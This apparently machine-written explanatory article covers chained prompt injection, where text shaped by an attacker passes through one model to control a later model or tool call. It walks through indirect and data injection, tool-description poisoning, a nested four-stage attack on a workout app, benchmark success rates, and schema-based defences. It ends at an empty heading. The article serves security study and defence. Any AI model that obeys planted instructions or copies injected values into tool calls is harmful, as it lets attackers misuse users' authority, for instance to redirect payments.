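# Chained prompt exploits: using one language model's output to control a later model or tool call

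## Chained model calls and how an attack enters them

A chained prompt exploit (chained exploit) is an attack in which text from one language model, shaped by an attacker, determines the input of a later model or tool call. A language model only produces text, but many applications pass that text to a second model that rewrites it, or to a program that looks something up, sends a message or moves money. An attacker who can influence the first model may therefore be able to choose what the later model or program receives, without having access to either.

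The upstream model produces output that the application passes to a downstream component, which can be another model, a tool or an ordinary program. The chain ends at a sink, the component where the output takes effect, such as a database, a shell (an operating system's command line) or a payment service.

### What a model receives and what it gives back

A model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. It repeatedly computes a likely next token and appends it to the sequence. Anything the developer wants to influence the answer has to be in this sequence, called the model's context. This includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents and the results of earlier actions. Special markers called role tags label each part of the sequence as system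 text, user text, tool output or the model's own writing. These labels also indicate how much authority the text has. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order: system prompts outrank user messages, and the model should use tool output as information but not follow instructions in it.

Part of the context describes tools. A tool call is structured model output that names a function and gives its arguments, the values to pass to it, such as a recipient, a path or a query. For each function the developer supplies a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, these definitions go into the system message, in a syntax on which the company has trained the model. The rest is a loop:

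1. The application sends the context, tool definitions included, to the model.
2. The model returns an answer or a tool call, for instance a weather function with Paris as the location.
3. The host program, meaning the application code around the model, parses the call, extracts the function's name and arguments, and runs the function.
4. The host program adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model again, until the model returns no further calls.

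Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." That is true but a little too reassuring, because the simplest implementation passes the model's arguments straight to the function. OpenAI's sample code, for example, decodes the arguments and passes them directly to a harmless horoscope lookup. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* shows more clearly how little separates the model's output from execution. The client code used a stop sequence, a marker at which generation halts, to catch the function call in the model's output, and then ran the function.

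Developers can turn on OpenAI's strict mode, which makes every call conform to the schema, so a payment function that needs three arguments gets three, each of the right type. Strict mode checks only form, so it accepts a fraudster's account number as readily as a supplier's. OpenAI also advises developers not to have the model fill in values the program already holds. If the code knows the order number for a refund, for example, the model shouldn't have to supply it. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also prevents an attacker who controls the model's output from changing those values.

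### The links in a chain

In the simplest link, the host program pastes the output of one model call into the context of another, which may go to the same model under a different system prompt. By then, the text usually no longer shows where its parts came from. For example, a summary merges a colleague's words, a web page and a stranger's email without marking which parts came from which source.

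Standard protocols now carry some of this traffic. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers agents, which are models equipped to carry out tasks through tools, and groups their communication by whether it is with users, other agents, or the environment of tools and data. Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol for communication with the environment in November 2024, and Google introduced the Agent-to-Agent Protocol for communication between agents in April 2025. Kong and colleagues warn that the attack surface grows considerably when the agents belong to different organisations. The developer of the receiving agent may know nothing about what the sending agent has been reading.

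A link from model to tool consists of the arguments in a tool call. The tool acts on these arguments, so a single wrong value can be enough for an attack to succeed.

Tools also return text, such as a web page, a file or a database row, which becomes context for the model's next step. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to send the result in a message whose role is "user", inside a block that identifies it as a tool result. Error messages are returned the same way. After an invalid call, Anthropic's model Claude tries again two or three times with corrections, so the text of an error can influence the next call. Some tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's own servers. The model can search, receive the results and search again several times before the developer's application sees anything, so the developer's code cannot inspect the results between searches.

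Even one agent with one tool is a chain, because the result of its first tool call shapes the model's output, and that output supplies the arguments of the second call.

### A supplier's email and a payment

Suppose a company uses two language models to help pay its invoices. Model A summarizes each supplier's email. Model B turns the summary into a payment request, which is a tool call with the payee account, amount and reference as arguments. A program parses the call and executes the payment.

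| Component | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Its system prompt and the supplier's email | A summary in plain prose |
| Model B | Its system prompt, the definition of the payment function and the summary | A tool call with payee account, amount and reference |
| Payment program | The tool call | A payment order, and a confirmation to model B |

The attacker controls only the email. They could be a dishonest supplier, someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox, or a stranger writing under the supplier's name. They can influence model B only through model A's summary. Both models have to copy the attacker's chosen account number exactly, and model B has to put it in the right argument. This makes the attack harder to carry out than an injection into a single model, but also harder to spot, because anyone who inspects model B's input sees a tidy summary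 written by the company's own software.

The email could simply state that the supplier has changed banks, without any instruction to a model. A faithful summary would include the false account number, and model B would copy it, even though every component worked as designed. This fraud predates language models, and a careful clerk guards against it by calling the supplier. An attacker who injects an instruction can also try to make model A omit from the summary the detail, such as a new account or an odd amount, that would prompt a clerk to call.

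### One sequence for instructions and data

Security engineers already knew a version of this problem in ordinary software, called code injection. A program builds a command by joining its own text with text from outside, and the interpreter executes part of the outside text as if the programmer had written it. The best-known case is SQL injection, in which the command is a database query. Parameterised queries reliably prevent it. The program sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the value separately, so the database never interprets the value as a command, whatever it contains.

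*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. The day before, Riley Goodside had published examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was asked to translate a sentence but obeyed an instruction inside it instead. Developers were building products the same way, by joining a fixed prompt and a user's text into one string. The security company Preamble had already reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. Willison hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, with instructions in one parameter and data in another. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted the two separately, and that injection through the data still worked on it.

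Four days later, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023, he had come to think that parameterised prompts would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement on the then-current architecture of language models.

Passing instructions and data as separate parameters does not help if both are joined into one sequence of tokens before the model computes anything. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. He warns that engineers who take the SQL comparison too far will expect a fix that may never come. Role tags and special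 training add a distinction, but the tags are also tokens in the sequence. They can make some outputs less likely but cannot rule them out, as a parameterised query can with some outcomes.

Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal activations of several models to recognise which role tag surrounded a passage. They put identical web text inside every tag so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to passages written in the style of a user's message but labelled as tool output. For one model, the classifier put the probability of user text at 87.6 percent, compared with 99.7 percent when the same kind of passage carried the correct user tag, so the wrong label made little difference. Attacks also succeeded more often when the classifiers measured more confusion about roles. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the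 success rate rose from 2 percent in the group with the least confusion to 70 percent in the group with the most.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary the tags should draw does not exist inside the model. They may be right, but models still often resist planted commands. In a separate test, the same researchers hid a plain fake user command in a web page that an agent had to summarise. One small open model followed the command in 26 percent of attempts, and each of the others did so in at most 2 percent. The researchers attribute this resistance to training on familiar attacks, not to the models recognising where the text came from. Whether or not they are right, models tend to ignore planted commands, but developers have no guarantee that they will.

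In the payment example, this affects model A first because it receives the email. Model B has even less information to help it detect the attack, since its system prompt tells it to turn summaries into payments and the summary arrives in the expected place and style. The developer who wrote both prompts had good reason to think of model A's output as internal. The payment program checks that the call is well formed and makes the payment, with no way to determine where the account number came from.

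### Indirect injection and the confused deputy

In direct prompt injection, the person typing into the application supplies the hostile instruction. Indirect prompt injection places instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else, as in the payment example. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, when researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI models, with access to search, web pages, email, an address book and a small memory, and also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant.

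Greshake and colleagues demonstrated a chained exploit, though they did not call it that. An assistant received an email with planted instructions, read the user's address book and forwarded the email to the contacts, so that a model handling the next person's mail would receive the same instructions. In another demonstration, the assistant stored part of the injection in its memory, and a new session picked it up when the user asked about the last conversation. They also noted that because the model determines when and how the application calls other services, an attacker who steers the model can steer those calls too. They found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain hostile prompts, but followed the same prompts when they came from a web page.

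These demonstrations show what can happen through worked examples, but they don't report success rates. The mock tools returned prepared content, and an injection aimed at a code-completion tool lost much of its effect inside larger programs. The concept has held up, and it doesn't depend on any particular attack continuing to work.

In such cases, the attacker gains the use of somebody else's authority. Hardy named this problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code, let users name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users did not. In the version told in UT Austin's lecture slides, *Confused Deputy*, a user names the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system checks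 the compiler's permission and allows the write, so the debugging output overwrites the billing data.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf. The payment program is one because it is allowed to move the company's money and the author of the email is not. Unlike in the Tymshare case, the attack enters the chain through a different component from the deputy. It enters through model A, which only summarises and has no authority to pay anyone, so a security review that examines each component separately could well judge it harmless and pass it. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies. He argues that engineers can repair a classical deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it causes.

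Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although the two terms are often confused. Willison (2024) objected to this confusion in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, and a short web note, *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, reproduces his distinction. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application and depends on untrusted text being joined to a developer's trusted prompt. Ye and colleagues use "injection" more broadly, to include jailbreaks in which a user's message imitates a higher-ranking role.

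Jailbreaks differ from chained exploits through indirect injection in who attacks whom. A jailbreaker is a user who wants output that the model's provider has forbidden. In a chained exploit through indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the output may be ordinary, such as a payment system's request to pay an invoice. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little here, because the only sign of danger in the request is whose account it names.

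### What the attacker can and cannot do

In the usual threat model, the attacker controls only some of the content that the application will process, and cannot alter the models, the system prompts or the code. An attacker who has already taken over the company's server does not need a chained exploit, and tampering with a model's training data is a different kind of attack.

Controlling content still gives an attacker many options. Greshake and colleagues describe several ways to deliver it, including leaving text on a public page for a search to retrieve, emailing it directly, and tricking users into pasting it in themselves. Email requires the least patience because the message goes straight to a chosen target and the attacker can send another the next day.

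Studies also differ in what else they allow the attacker, mainly whether the attacker knows the system prompts and how many attempts the attacker gets. Both strongly affect reported success rates. In the payment example, a fair starting assumption is that the attacker can guess roughly what the company's software does but sees neither the summary nor the tool call, and learns of success only when money arrives. David C expects attackers to need several tries for similar reasons, and recommends that defenders watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. He measures the damage from a successful try as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools, which here means a payment to any account, for any amount the payment program will accept.

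## How an attacker's text becomes the argument of a tool call

To divert the payment, the attacker needs model B to write a specific account number in a specific field of the tool call. Model B generates the whole call, including that number, token by token from whatever its context contains, rather than receiving the number as a separate value.

### How a model fills in a parameter

The tool definitions are already in the model's context when a request arrives. If a tool comes from an outside server through the Model Context Protocol, that server also supplies its definition. As Dai, Sun and colleagues describe in *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026), the model then compares the request with the tools' descriptions and decides which tool to call, if any. Next it writes a value for each parameter, usually in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields. The tool's schema, which often includes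 a line of explanation for each parameter, guides the model's choice of values.

In the payment example, model B has only one tool to choose from, but filling in the payee account takes more judgement. If the summary mentions an old account and a new one, model B has to choose between them, and anything in the context can affect the choice, including the wording of the summary, the system prompt, and the schema's description of the field. Model B has no fixed source for the account, whereas a conventional program would read it from one, such as a column in a supplier database, and a reviewer could point to the line of code that does so.

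### Three ways to plant a value

The most familiar way is to make the model obey an instruction. The instruction can make an agent drop its task and do something else, which is what *prompt injection* usually brings to mind, or it can change a single value and leave the task alone. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) includes an attack in which planted text tells the agent to use the user's social security number wherever it needs the phone number. The agent still makes the tool call the user wanted, but one field holds the wrong piece of private data. In a related attack, the agent adds the phone number to every tool call. A filter can look for such attacks because the context contains a sentence telling the model what to do.

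An attacker can also supply a false value as ordinary data, without any instruction. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) uses the term data-flow attack for feeding an agent wrong values inside an otherwise legitimate workflow. In the simplest version, a model reads untrusted content and gives a false answer of the right type, for instance that an issue in a bug tracker is marked critical when it isn't. According to the paper, such errors will probably reduce an agent's usefulness more often than its security, unless the agent acts on the answer. A payment program acts on the payee account immediately. The email announcing a change of bank is a data-flow attack, and it works without an instruction to model B because model B already copies account numbers from summaries.

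*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) studies a more deceptive variant, in which the model mistakes the attacker's data for trusted data. For example, an agent receives an email as a record with several fields. The mail service supplies the sender's address, but the sender controls the body. If the model mistakes part of the body for a sender's address, it will attribute a request to a person who never made it.

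Choi and colleagues formally distinguish data injection from instruction injection. Let I be the instructions in the context, D_T the trusted data and D_U the untrusted data. The attacker's text D_A always arrives inside D_U. An instruction injection succeeds when the model responds much as it would if D_A were part of I. A data injection succeeds when the model responds as if D_A were part of D_T. The agent then continues with the user's task, using the attacker's values. Against the strongest agent defences they tested, instruction injection succeeded in 0.0 to 0.7 percent of attempts and data injection in up to 50.0 percent, which is the worst case, not an average. The rates differ because those defences stop data from acting as instructions, and a false sender address isn't an instruction.

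The bank-change email can work even if the model keeps every field separate. A real supplier would also announce new bank details in the body of an email, so the model would still have to determine whether the announcement is genuine.

In tool-description poisoning, the attacker supplies a tool, or at least its description, and words the description so that the model fills in a parameter wrongly. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a project report, but the poisoned description of a file-reading tool leads the agent to request the user's private login key instead. The report is harmless, and the tool does what its code specifies with the path it receives. The agent chooses the wrong file before it has read any outside document, and because the description is in the context for every request, the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

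On one benchmark, MCP Security Bench, Dai and colleagues report an average success rate of 95.32 percent for calls to the targeted tool with the targeted arguments. This rate assumes the poisoned description is already in the context, so it doesn't include the chance that a user connects the attacker's tool. The invoicing company would not be exposed, because its only tool is its own payment function.

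A malicious tool can also use its parameters to collect data. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works if the agent selects the malicious tool and passes its context to it as arguments, and the tool's code sends those arguments to the attacker. The context may include the user's request, the conversation so far and the list of installed tools. A tool normally receives the current conversation only if the model writes it into an argument, so restricting access to the user's files doesn't prevent the attack. The attacker doesn't know the stolen text in advance, so nobody can judge success by comparing the argument with a value fixed beforehand.

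### The target specification

For attacks that do have a fixed value in mind, Dai and colleagues give a definition that works for all three ways of planting it. A tool call is a pair

c = (t, args),

where t is the tool and args[k] is the value the model wrote for parameter k. The attacker chooses a tool t\* and a target specification, a set of pairs

T = {(k₁, v₁), …, (kₙ, vₙ)},

each of which names a parameter and the exact value wanted for it. The attack succeeds if and only if t = t\* and args[kᵢ] = vᵢ for every pair in T. There is no partial credit. The attack success rate is then the share of attempts that pass this test.

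For the company's invoices, t\* is the payment function. If the attacker cares only about where the money goes, the target specification has one pair, consisting of the payee parameter and the attacker's account number. If the attacker also wants the amount to be 9,800 euros and the reference to match a genuine invoice, the specification has three pairs, and a call with the right account but 980 euros fails. Adding pairs can't raise the success rate on a given set of runs, because every call that matches all three values also matches the first.

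Studies of prompt injection rarely apply a test this strict. The outcomes that they count as successes range over roughly four degrees of control:

| Degree of control | What the attacker obtains | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Some harmful call | A call that the user did not want | Any wrong payment, such as a duplicate |
| The chosen tool | A call to the tool the attacker picked | A call to the payment function |
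| One exact argument | The attacker's value in one parameter | The attacker's account as payee, with any amount |
| All exact arguments, with the user's task completed | Every value in the target specification, while the user also gets what they asked for | The attacker's account, amount and reference, and the supplier still gets paid |

In this example, a call to the right tool is not evidence that an attack succeeded. Model B calls the payment function for every honest invoice, so a study that counted these calls would report an attack success rate of 100 percent on a day without attacks. A matching account number is much better evidence, because the attacker invented it and model B would be very unlikely to write it unless it appeared in the email.

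The highest degree is awkward for a different reason. If the attacker's account replaces the supplier's, the supplier goes unpaid and the company's task has failed, whatever the confirmation shows. The attacker could take money and still complete the task only through a second payment, which an accountant might notice as an extra line in the bank statement. Replacing the payee keeps the number of payments as expected, but the supplier will eventually ask for its money. Completing the user's task makes an attack harder to notice when the attacker steals a copy, such as a forwarded document, but an attacker stealing money has to choose between an extra payment and an unpaid supplier.

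Testing for exact equality works better for account numbers than for database queries or program code. An account number with one wrong digit is useless to the attacker, but a query with an extra space or different capitalization may do what the attacker wanted and still fail the test. For queries and code, it makes more sense to check the effect.

### Copying account numbers and copying code

If a model miscopies each token independently with probability ε, it copies a string of T tokens exactly with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. At an error rate of one in a thousand, that probability is 98 percent for 20 tokens and about 14 percent for 2,000. Under this assumption, a short identifier should be copied exactly far more often than a long block of code.

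Some measurements fit this. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open-weight models lists of long decimal numbers to copy into a Python program. With 100 numbers, 44 percent of the outputs under one prompt and 39 percent under another contained every number. None of the 4,400 outputs for lists of 300 or 500 numbers did. The scoring checked only that each number appeared somewhere in the output, so numbers in the wrong order would have passed. Accuracy per number also fell as the lists grew, so the errors were not independent and the simple formula is too optimistic for long outputs.

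Length is only part of the explanation, though. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 characters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly, but they often stopped too early or too late on long runs of the same letter. In the test by Haque and colleagues, most runs failed on 100 decimals, which is also about 3,000 characters of text, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

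Models seem to copy by matching the last few tokens they have written with the place where those tokens occur in the source, then writing the token that comes next there. This works in random text, where those tokens occur only once, but in a repetitive string they occur in many places and the model loses its position. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings chosen for their repeated parts. Accuracy fell with length and repetition, often to well below 50 percent on the longer inputs. They point out that agents rely on the same ability when copying parameters from a configuration file into a function call.

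One of these tests used an actual tool call. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested whether two models could pass a repetitive sequence to a recording tool word for word. One model copied sequences of up to 420 items exactly, and the other up to 448. Beyond that, one model left out 50 to 200 items and the other duplicated content, making the argument as much as 475 items too long, but the calls still went through.

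Current models can reliably copy an account number of about twenty characters, which is too short to contain the long repeats that confuse them. They are more likely to make mistakes in long code, particularly if it contains tables of similar entries, although an attacker can tolerate small differences if the code still runs. However, in all of these tests the model was explicitly told to copy, and none compared short identifiers with code in an attack. Model A is more likely to leave the supplier's false account number out of the summary than to copy it incorrectly.

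### What benchmarks count as success

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for indirect prompt injection against agents with tools. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case begins just after a tool has returned text containing the attacker's instruction. For attacks that do direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, the paper counts a success if the agent's next action is to run the harmful tool. It describes no check on the arguments, so a transfer of the wrong sum to the wrong person would count. GPT-4, prompted to act as an agent, made the harmful call in 14.7 percent of the scored runs.

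Their attacks on private data show how much a loose definition of success can inflate the success rate. For an attack to succeed fully, the agent had to retrieve the data and then send it to the attacker. Claude 2 retrieved the data in 26.5 percent of cases but completed both steps in only 14.8 percent, so counting retrieval alone would have made its rate almost 80 percent higher. For GPT-4 the difference would have been small, because it retrieved the data in 32.7 percent of cases and completed both steps in 31.9 percent. A loosely measured rate therefore can't be converted into a strict one by applying a standard discount. Counting retrieval alone also makes the two models look more alike, since Claude 2's rate is about four-fifths of GPT-4's for retrieval but less than half of it for completed thefts.

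Zhan and colleagues left runs with malformed or empty output out of their attack success rates because a model that fails to act hasn't resisted anything. Their main results cover only agents with valid output in more than half of the runs, so the exclusion could at most roughly double a rate. This is reasonable for comparing how well models resist, but a company that wants to know how often money would leave its account needs the rate over all runs.

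*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) judges an attack by the effects of the agent's tool calls rather than by the calls themselves. Its agents work in simulated environments for office work, team chat, travel and banking, whose contents change as the agents act. The first version paired 97 user tasks with attacker goals to produce 629 security cases. After each run, ordinary code inspects the environment to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

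One of the benchmark's banking tasks closely resembles the payment example. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account, which fixes the payee but not the amount. Both goals need the same tool. Across the benchmark, the tools required for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack in 17 percent of cases. In those cases, it is hard to tell from the agent's choice of tool whether it carried out the user's task or the attack.

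An attack's measured success rate can fall to zero when its goal has several parts. One attack in the travel environment tried to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, often because the model did only one of the two. In the team-chat environment, attacks on the same model succeeded 92 percent of the time, so an average over both environments would not represent either. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the team-chat rate may be high because the attacker controlled a large share of what the tools returned there.

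AgentDojo also reports utility under attack, the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task without side effects from the attack. Together with the attack success rate, this shows whether an attack disrupts the user's work. The two figures don't show how often an attacker achieves the highest degree of control, where the attack succeeds and the user's task also gets done, because the headline results count those runs with all other successful attacks.

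The 2024 rates are out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) covers 13 models from six providers and judges success from the state of the environment and the record of tool calls. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 combinations of user task and attack. It also mentions a useful control, in which the agent receives the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails at that request, a low attack success rate may reflect inability rather than resistance.

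*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) replaced the simulation with a real installation of OpenClaw, an agent that works through a user's accounts and files. The researchers gave it live test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. An attack counts as successful only if the injected content affected what the agent did and the attacker's concrete goal was achieved. The first condition excludes mistakes an agent makes unprompted, the problem that made calls to the payment function useless as evidence. A language model judged each run, and for goals with a visible effect the researchers also checked evidence such as sent emails and transaction records.

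Across 169 cases, success rates ranged from 10.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The route by which the text arrived made more difference than the model:

| Where the injected text arrived | Cases per model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 50% |
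| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Public tutorial page | 50 | 0% | 20% |

All five models failed in every group-chat case, at least partly because OpenClaw labelled messages from any member of the group as coming from the user. Those cases account for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Without them, the attack success rate drops from 10.7 to 1.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, but only from 27.2 to 20.1 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. The overall rates therefore depend heavily on how many cases of each kind the test set includes.

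Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, and that their judge, GPT-5.3, belongs to the same family as one of the models under test. Only one of the 50 email attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10 percent. The totals also combine different degrees of control, because switching off a firewall takes little precision but a transfer to the attacker's wallet requires an exact address.

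The email cases, with rates between 2 and 20 percent, are the closest to the company's situation. In those cases the agent that read the email also made the tool call, whereas the supplier's email has to pass through model A's summary before model B writes anything.

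## Passing an instruction through a fixed sequence of models

The invoicing company's two models form a fixed pipeline, because its code always calls model A and then model B, whatever the email contains. Many applications have longer pipelines. One call rewrites the user's query, another picks the part of the application that should handle it, a third produces structured data, and the last turns that data into prose. Because the order is fixed, an attacker has to work through the text that passes from call to call. If a model chose the next step at run time, the attacker might be able to change the order too.

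*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) defines a strict version in which every stage after the first reads only the previous stage's output. Legitimate information gets lost at the interfaces between stages, where the paper reports accuracy losses of up to 40 points. An attacker's instruction has to get through the same interfaces. The paper also describes re-grounding, which gives a later stage the original problem. In the payment example, that would mean showing model B the supplier's email along with the summary. Model B might make fewer mistakes, but the attacker would no longer need model A to pass the instruction on.

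### The four calls of the Workout Planner

In *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks*, Capitella, who works for the security company WithSecure, traces an attack through four model calls in Workout Planner. WithSecure built this application to resemble those its testers had come across. The application uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and LangChain, a framework for linking model calls.

In normal use, someone asks for a muscle-building plan with three sessions a week and none on Mondays. The enrichment call rewrites the request in more detail, and the routing call chooses which part of the application should answer it. The plan call then returns JSON containing only whole numbers, which identify exercises in a database and give the sets and repetitions. The summary call turns these numbers into readable text.

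The attacker sends one query with several instructions nested inside it, which Capitella compares to Russian dolls. The outermost instruction gives the enrichment model a made-up technical reason to copy a passage word for word into its output. In that passage, the attacker asks for a short beginner's workout, tells the routing model that only one destination is available, and tells the plan model to add an extra field to its JSON. The text for that field is the innermost instruction, which tells the summary model to output only a sentence chosen by the attacker.

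| Call | What goes in | What the attacker needs to come out | Form the next step requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | The attacker's query | The nested passage, copied in full | A JSON object with the rewritten query in a named field |
| Routing | The rewritten query | The workout plan as destination | The name of a supported destination |
| Plan | The rewritten query | A normal plan plus one extra field | JSON with the expected fields |
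| Summary | The JSON plan and the user's profile | The attacker's sentence | Any text, which the browser displays |

The routing and plan models read the same rewritten query, so the passage has to contain instructions for both without disrupting either. The genuine workout request probably helps, because the plan model is more likely to fill in the expected fields when it has something to plan.

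In Capitella's demonstration, the attacker controlled both the extra field and the entire summary. He reports no success rate, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the demonstration shows that an instruction can get through four calls but not how often it does. In the basic version, the attacker is the user, and only they see the result. To show harm to someone else, Capitella assumed that the application accepts queries through a web link. When a victim clicked the attacker's link, the application ran the attacker's query with the victim's profile in the model's context, and the summary made the victim's browser send the profile to the attacker's server.

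### Errors that hide a successful injection

Capitella also shows two simpler injections that appear to fail. The first was a request for malicious code with an instruction not to use JSON. The enrichment model returned the code without JSON, but the application expected a JSON object containing a rewritten query, so the parser raised an error and processing stopped. The second was a request for some ideas, followed by an instruction to print an offensive sentence. The enrichment model did not print the sentence and instead wrote a harmless query about exercising at home, which the routing model marked as unsupported.

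A tester who sees only the application's final response would count both as failures. But in the first case the enrichment model did what the attacker wanted and only got the format wrong, while in the second it kept to the format and dropped the attack. Without each model's output, the tester can't tell the two apart and might wrongly conclude that the enrichment model resists injections. An attacker who knows the expected format can correct the first failure, which is why Capitella's nested query asks for the JSON that the single-step attack did not produce.

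Parsing errors are also common without an attacker, so they are weak evidence of an attack. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) ran a fixed three-step pipeline on nine models, with the required format stated in the prompt. Of 3,997 attempts, 28.2 percent failed validation. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3.5 percent of its attempts. The most common problem was JSON wrapped in code-block markers. When Verma removed the markers, 52 percent of those outputs still broke another rule, usually a length limit, that the original error message hadn't mentioned.

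Workout Planner stopped at the parsing error, but Verma's pipeline sends the error back to the model and lets it try up to three more times. In all, 948 of 973 runs finished. An attacker might benefit from these retries, because the error message gives the required format while the injected text is still in the model's context. Verma didn't test attacks, so this is a conjecture.

Sometimes an attacker only needs to break the format of a model's output. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a paper on models that detect phishing pages, warns that an injection can disable the pipeline through malformed output even when the model's judgement is intact. The attack succeeds if the surrounding program lets a page through whenever the check crashes.

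### Why the extra field carried the instruction

In Capitella's demonstration, the plan call was meant to be the safe step, but the code didn't enforce the format specified in the prompt. The declared fields hold only integers, and an integer can't contain a command, as *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) argues. Capitella describes this format as resistant to injection because a program can check the JSON and discard anything that deviates. The application instead passed on the whole object, including the undeclared field, and the summary model followed the instruction in that field.

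The article doesn't name the parser that Workout Planner uses, but this gap is easy to create by accident. One of LangChain's JSON parsers uses a schema to write format instructions for the model, then returns any valid JSON without checking it against the schema. OpenAI's developer guide *structured outputs* warns of a similar gap in the company's older JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but not the right fields. Strict mode requires developers to forbid undeclared fields, and the model then generates only the declared ones.

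Pydantic, a widely used Python library for checking data, takes a middle course. By default it ignores undeclared fields, so they don't appear in the checked object but don't cause an error either. Verma's pipeline used this default. Whether an attacker's extra field survives then depends on which version of the data the program passes on:

| How the program handles the plan | What happens to the extra field |
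|---|---|
| Parses the JSON without checking fields | It reaches the summary model |
| Checks with Pydantic's default, then forwards the original text | It reaches the summary model even though the check passed |
| Checks with Pydantic's default, then forwards the checked object | It disappears without an error |
| Forbids undeclared fields | The program rejects the whole output |
| Uses OpenAI's strict mode | The model can't write it |

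Rejecting the output is more useful than silently dropping the field, because the error gives the developer something to investigate. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) describes a guard that instead approved tool calls with an undeclared field and logged only the declared argument.

Strict validation would have removed the innermost instruction before it reached the summary model. The attacker would still have controlled the rewritten query and the choice of destination, and could have tried to influence the numbers. For example, a plan with 500 repetitions is valid unless the schema sets a maximum. The summary model also reads the user's profile, which includes a free-text field, so an attacker who could edit a profile would have another way to reach the model.

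### What still fits through a permitted field

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) argues that injected instructions typically fail strict checks, such as whether a value is an age between 0 and 120 or the name of a real city. The argument is convincing for instructions, but a false value such as the attacker's account number still passes.

Many pipelines need free text. Workout Planner's rewritten query has to be ordinary language, and a schema that declares it as text will accept either a workout request or a nested attack. The same limit applies when a program fixes every step in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent that reads a calendar and emails the result to someone called John, and concedes that an injection in the calendar can still change the content of that email.

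In the payment example, the reference is the permitted free-text field. A strict schema accepts either an invoice number or a sentence addressed to a language model there. If the company later used a model to match its bank statement against its invoices, that model would read the sentence in a record of the company's own payments.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed schemas between steps because they close free-form channels that attackers could use. It adds that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but don't fully remove it. A pipeline like Workout Planner can follow this advice by passing prose only between steps that need it. The link between the plan and summary calls didn't need prose, so it could have used a fixed schema.

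### How one model's message can mislead the next

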